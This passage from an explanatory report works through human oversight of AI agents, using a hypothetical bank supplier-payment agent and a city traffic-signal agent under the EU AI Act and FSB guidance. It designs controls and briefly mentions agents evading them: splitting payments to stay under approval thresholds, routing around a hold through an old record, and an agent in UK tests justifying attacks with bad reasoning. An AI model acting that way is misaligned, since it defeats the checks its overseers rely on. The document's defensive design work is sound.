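| Principles for industrial control | Advice | Operators of physical infrastructure and equipment |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Law, but not yet applicable | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in the EU |
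| Rules on trading, payments and vehicle approval | Law, already applicable | Firms in those sectors |

Advice can still have legal effects. A customer can write the five-country guidance into a contract, and a court deciding whether a company was careless might consider what the agencies recommended.

### A bank agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a bank in the euro area uses an agent to pay its own suppliers. The agent reads about 400 invoices a day, matches each to an order and prepares the payment. The AI Act treats some banking systems as high-risk, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness, but not this one. The Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a mistaken payment to a supplier threatens none of them. Article 14 would therefore not apply, even after 2027. The FSB's practices and the five-country guidance would be the most relevant advice. The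 bank would also have to follow the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which already requires financial firms to manage technology risks and report major incidents.

The FSB's draft suggests human approval "above a certain value" but lets the bank choose that value. In an example with invented figures, a bank can compare three thresholds, assuming each review takes four minutes.

| Staff approve payments of at least | Reviews a day | Staff time | Total paid without review |
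|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 160 | 10 h 40 min | €96,000 |
| €5,000 | 60 | 4 h | €346,000 |
| €50,000 | 10 | 40 min | €1,246,000 |

The bank pays out about €2.7 million a day. With a threshold of €5,000, staff would read only 15% of the payments but cover 87% of the money. That threshold looks reasonable, and the bank could require two people to approve payments of €50,000 or more.

A threshold based on value is not enough by itself. Criminals often write to a company in a supplier's name and ask it to send future payments to a new account, and an agent that reads email could be deceived as easily as a clerk. Any change to a supplier's account should require approval, even for a €300 invoice, and someone should phone the supplier on a number the bank already had. As in trading, an agent could also split a large payment to stay under the threshold, so the bank needs to limit the total paid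 to each supplier.

The accounts manager, and the night staff if the agent runs at night, should be able to stop it by withdrawing its access to the payment system. Neither the FSB's draft nor the AI Act sets a maximum time for this, so the bank has to work out how much it could lose before someone stops the agent. If a fault made the agent pay €4,999 every second, it would spend €400,000 in about 80 seconds, and staff are unlikely to notice and react that quickly. A hard limit of €400,000 a day on unreviewed payments would cover normal business and stop the agent automatically.

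Banks in the euro area must offer instant payments, which reach the recipient within ten seconds and are hard to recover. Most suppliers can wait a day, so the bank could bar the agent from instant payments and release its ordinary payments in a batch each evening. Staff would then have until evening to withdraw a bad payment.

In its draft, the FSB suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and the result. The bank should also record who approved each payment and how long they took, since the FSB wants firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything unchanged. The value of the recorded reasoning is less clear. GFMA asked regulators to work out with industry whether a model's written reasoning counts as an explanation of its actions. In the UK tests, an agent justified attacks with bad arguments, which is a reason to be cautious about relying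 on such reasoning.

### A city agent that sets traffic signals

Suppose a European city uses an agent to set the timing of signals at 300 junctions, changing each one every five minutes. That is 3,600 changes an hour, or one a second, so no operator could approve each change. Traffic engineers could instead approve limits in advance, such as a minimum time for pedestrians to cross and a maximum wait on each road. The agent could act freely within these limits, but would need an operator's approval to go outside them, to change more than 20 junctions at once, or to change any signal on the route to a hospital.

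The five-country guidance and the industrial control principles cover a city, though the FSB's practices do not. If the city followed the guidance and the principles, the agent would send its proposed timings to a separate program with fixed rules instead of connecting directly to the signals. The program would reject any timings outside the engineers' limits and pass on the rest. Roadside signal controllers normally have their own protection against showing green to conflicting streams of traffic. If the agent cannot change that protection, the worst it can do is time the signals badly.

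Whether Article 14 would apply from December 2027 is open to interpretation. The provider could argue that the agent only reduces congestion, because the roadside controllers prevent collisions. The city's ambulance service might reply that bad timing can delay an ambulance, and that pedestrians who wait too long start crossing on red. The second argument seems stronger, because the definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people. A cautious city would treat the agent as high-risk from the start. Under the Act's transitional rules, public authorities have until August 2030 to make some older systems comply, so a city that installs its agent early may have more time after December 2027.

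As a fallback, each junction should return to a fixed timetable stored in its own controller, which still works if the connection to the agent fails. Turning the signals off instead would be unsafe, as the San Francisco blackout showed. The duty operator should be able to order the return to fixed timetables with one command, for one district or the whole city. If the controllers switch within two 90-second signal cycles, the change takes at most three minutes.

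The operator also needs to know when to give the order. Suppose that, compared with an agent that works well, the fixed timetable adds 25 hours to drivers' total delay for every hour it is in use, and a faulty agent adds 100. The operator should then switch to the timetable whenever there is more than a 25% chance that the agent is faulty, without waiting for proof. If ambulances might be affected, an even smaller chance would justify switching. A city could work out a threshold like this before launch and write it into the operator's instructions.

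The table compares the two deployments. The last column covers only the FSB's draft and the AI Act.

| Question | Bank agent | City agent | What the texts leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | Accounts staff, or two people for the largest payments | Engineers set limits in advance; the duty operator approves exceptions | How much time and training an approver needs |
| Above what threshold? | €5,000, or any change of account | More than 20 junctions, or any timing outside the limits | Every actual figure |
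| Who can stop it? | Accounts manager or night staff | Duty operator | Whether someone must always be on duty |
| How fast? | The daily cap acts within about 80 seconds | Three minutes after the order | Any maximum time to stop |
| What is logged? | Invoice, tools used, reasoning, approver and review time | Old and new timings, traffic data, rejected proposals and operator's orders | Whether a model's written reasoning counts as an explanation |

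Some of these gaps are sensible. A single time limit for stopping would have to cover both payment agents and traffic systems, and would probably suit neither. But a deployer could satisfy every text in the table with a stop procedure that takes an hour. To close that gap without setting a single limit, regulators could require each deployer to declare its own time to stop, estimate the harm that could occur in that time, and prove in a drill that it can stop that quickly.

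### When a stop button comes too late

Legal scholars have raised the more basic objection that a stop button helps only if people have time to press it before most of the harm occurs, and rollback (returning a system to its earlier state) works only if the action's effects are reversible. In the Melbourne gym case, the harm was complete before the user knew of it. A company could meet the wording of Article 14 with a button that never makes a difference, and the employee assigned to press it might then take the blame.

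The objection is convincing for single, irreversible actions. It is weaker for harm that builds up over time, as Knight Capital's losses did, because an early stop can still prevent most of it. Article 14 also requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so a provider whose agent can do irreversible harm in a second would struggle to argue that a stop button alone makes oversight effective.

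One response is real-time confirmation, in which the agent pauses just before an irreversible action and continues only if a person agrees, so that nobody has to stop the action after it is too late. This suits the bank, which has 60 such payments a day. The city has a signal change every second, too many for a person to confirm, so it has to rely on the limits instead.

Confirmation is less disruptive if the software holds only the risky branch of a plan. Suppose the bank's agent plans to pay 40 invoices, and one supplier has asked for payment to a new account. The plan contains these steps:

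1. Pay the 39 suppliers whose details are unchanged.
2. Change the remaining supplier's account number.
3. Pay that supplier.
4. Send the accounts department a list of completed payments.

The software holds step 2 for a person to check. Step 3 must also wait because it depends on step 2, but the agent can carry out step 1 and send a partial list. If the person takes three hours to phone the supplier, only one supplier waits.

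This works only if the software knows which steps depend on each other. For example, cities often time the lights along a main road so that a car leaving one junction on green reaches the next on green. If the software holds a change at one junction and lets the next four go ahead, cars may arrive at a red light and queue back through the junction behind. The city would have to hold the whole road's plan or none of it. An agent may also look for another way to reach its goal when one branch is on hold, such as paying the supplier through an old record. The payment system therefore has to enforce the hold on every payment to that supplier.

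### Widening an agent's autonomy

Another reply to the objection is graduated autonomy, in which a deployer starts an agent on tasks where stopping it late would do little harm, and gives it more freedom as it builds up a good record. The five-country guidance recommends this approach, and the FSB's draft suggests limiting agents' contact with outside systems until the firm is confident that the agents can use those systems safely. The bank might first have the agent prepare payments without sending any, then let it send those that staff approve, and only later let it make small payments without approval.

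Deciding how good a record must be is harder. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a serious error in fewer than one payment in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 consecutive payments without such an error. The table uses the same invented bank.

| Size of payment | Payments a day | Working days to reach 3,000 | Average loss a day at one error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1,000 | 240 | 13 | €96 |
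| €1,000 to €5,000 | 100 | 30 | €250 |
| €5,000 to €50,000 | 50 | 60 | €900 |
| Over €50,000 | 10 | 300 | €1,500 |

The bank gathers evidence about the agent most slowly for the largest payments, where it needs that evidence most. After 13 working days, the agent could have a good enough record to make the smallest payments alone. For the largest, the same proof would take more than a year, and one error in 1,000 payments would still cost the bank an average of €1,500 a day if it recovered nothing. Approving those ten payments takes one person 40 minutes a day, or two people a combined 80 minutes. The bank would do better to keep approving them permanently than to wait until the agent qualifies to make them alone.

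The record is also unreliable if reviewers approve everything without reading it. To check for this, the bank should compare the payments with later complaints from suppliers and have someone recheck a random sample. A record from quiet months is poor evidence of what an agent will do in a crisis. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark traffic signals, but that did not prove the company could handle requests from all its cars at once. A clean record is also little evidence that an agent can resist fraud if no criminal has yet tried to deceive it.

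A deployer also has to be willing to move an agent back a step, or not to promote it at all. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large international bank tested a machine learning model for its trading business and found that it did not consistently outperform the existing non-AI model. The training data also did not represent the conditions in which the model would be used. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

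Moving an agent back should be faster than moving it forward. If the supplier agent sends one payment to a criminal's account, the bank can return the agent to full approval the same day and investigate afterwards. A new model, tool or set of instructions should also send it back at least one step, because the earlier version made the 3,000 payments. Monthly model updates could make this burdensome, since payments of €5,000 to €50,000 need 60 working days to build up a record. The bank could ask the model's supplier to keep the old version available for longer, or it could run the new version alongside the old one, without letting the new one make payments, and compare their decisions on the same invoices.
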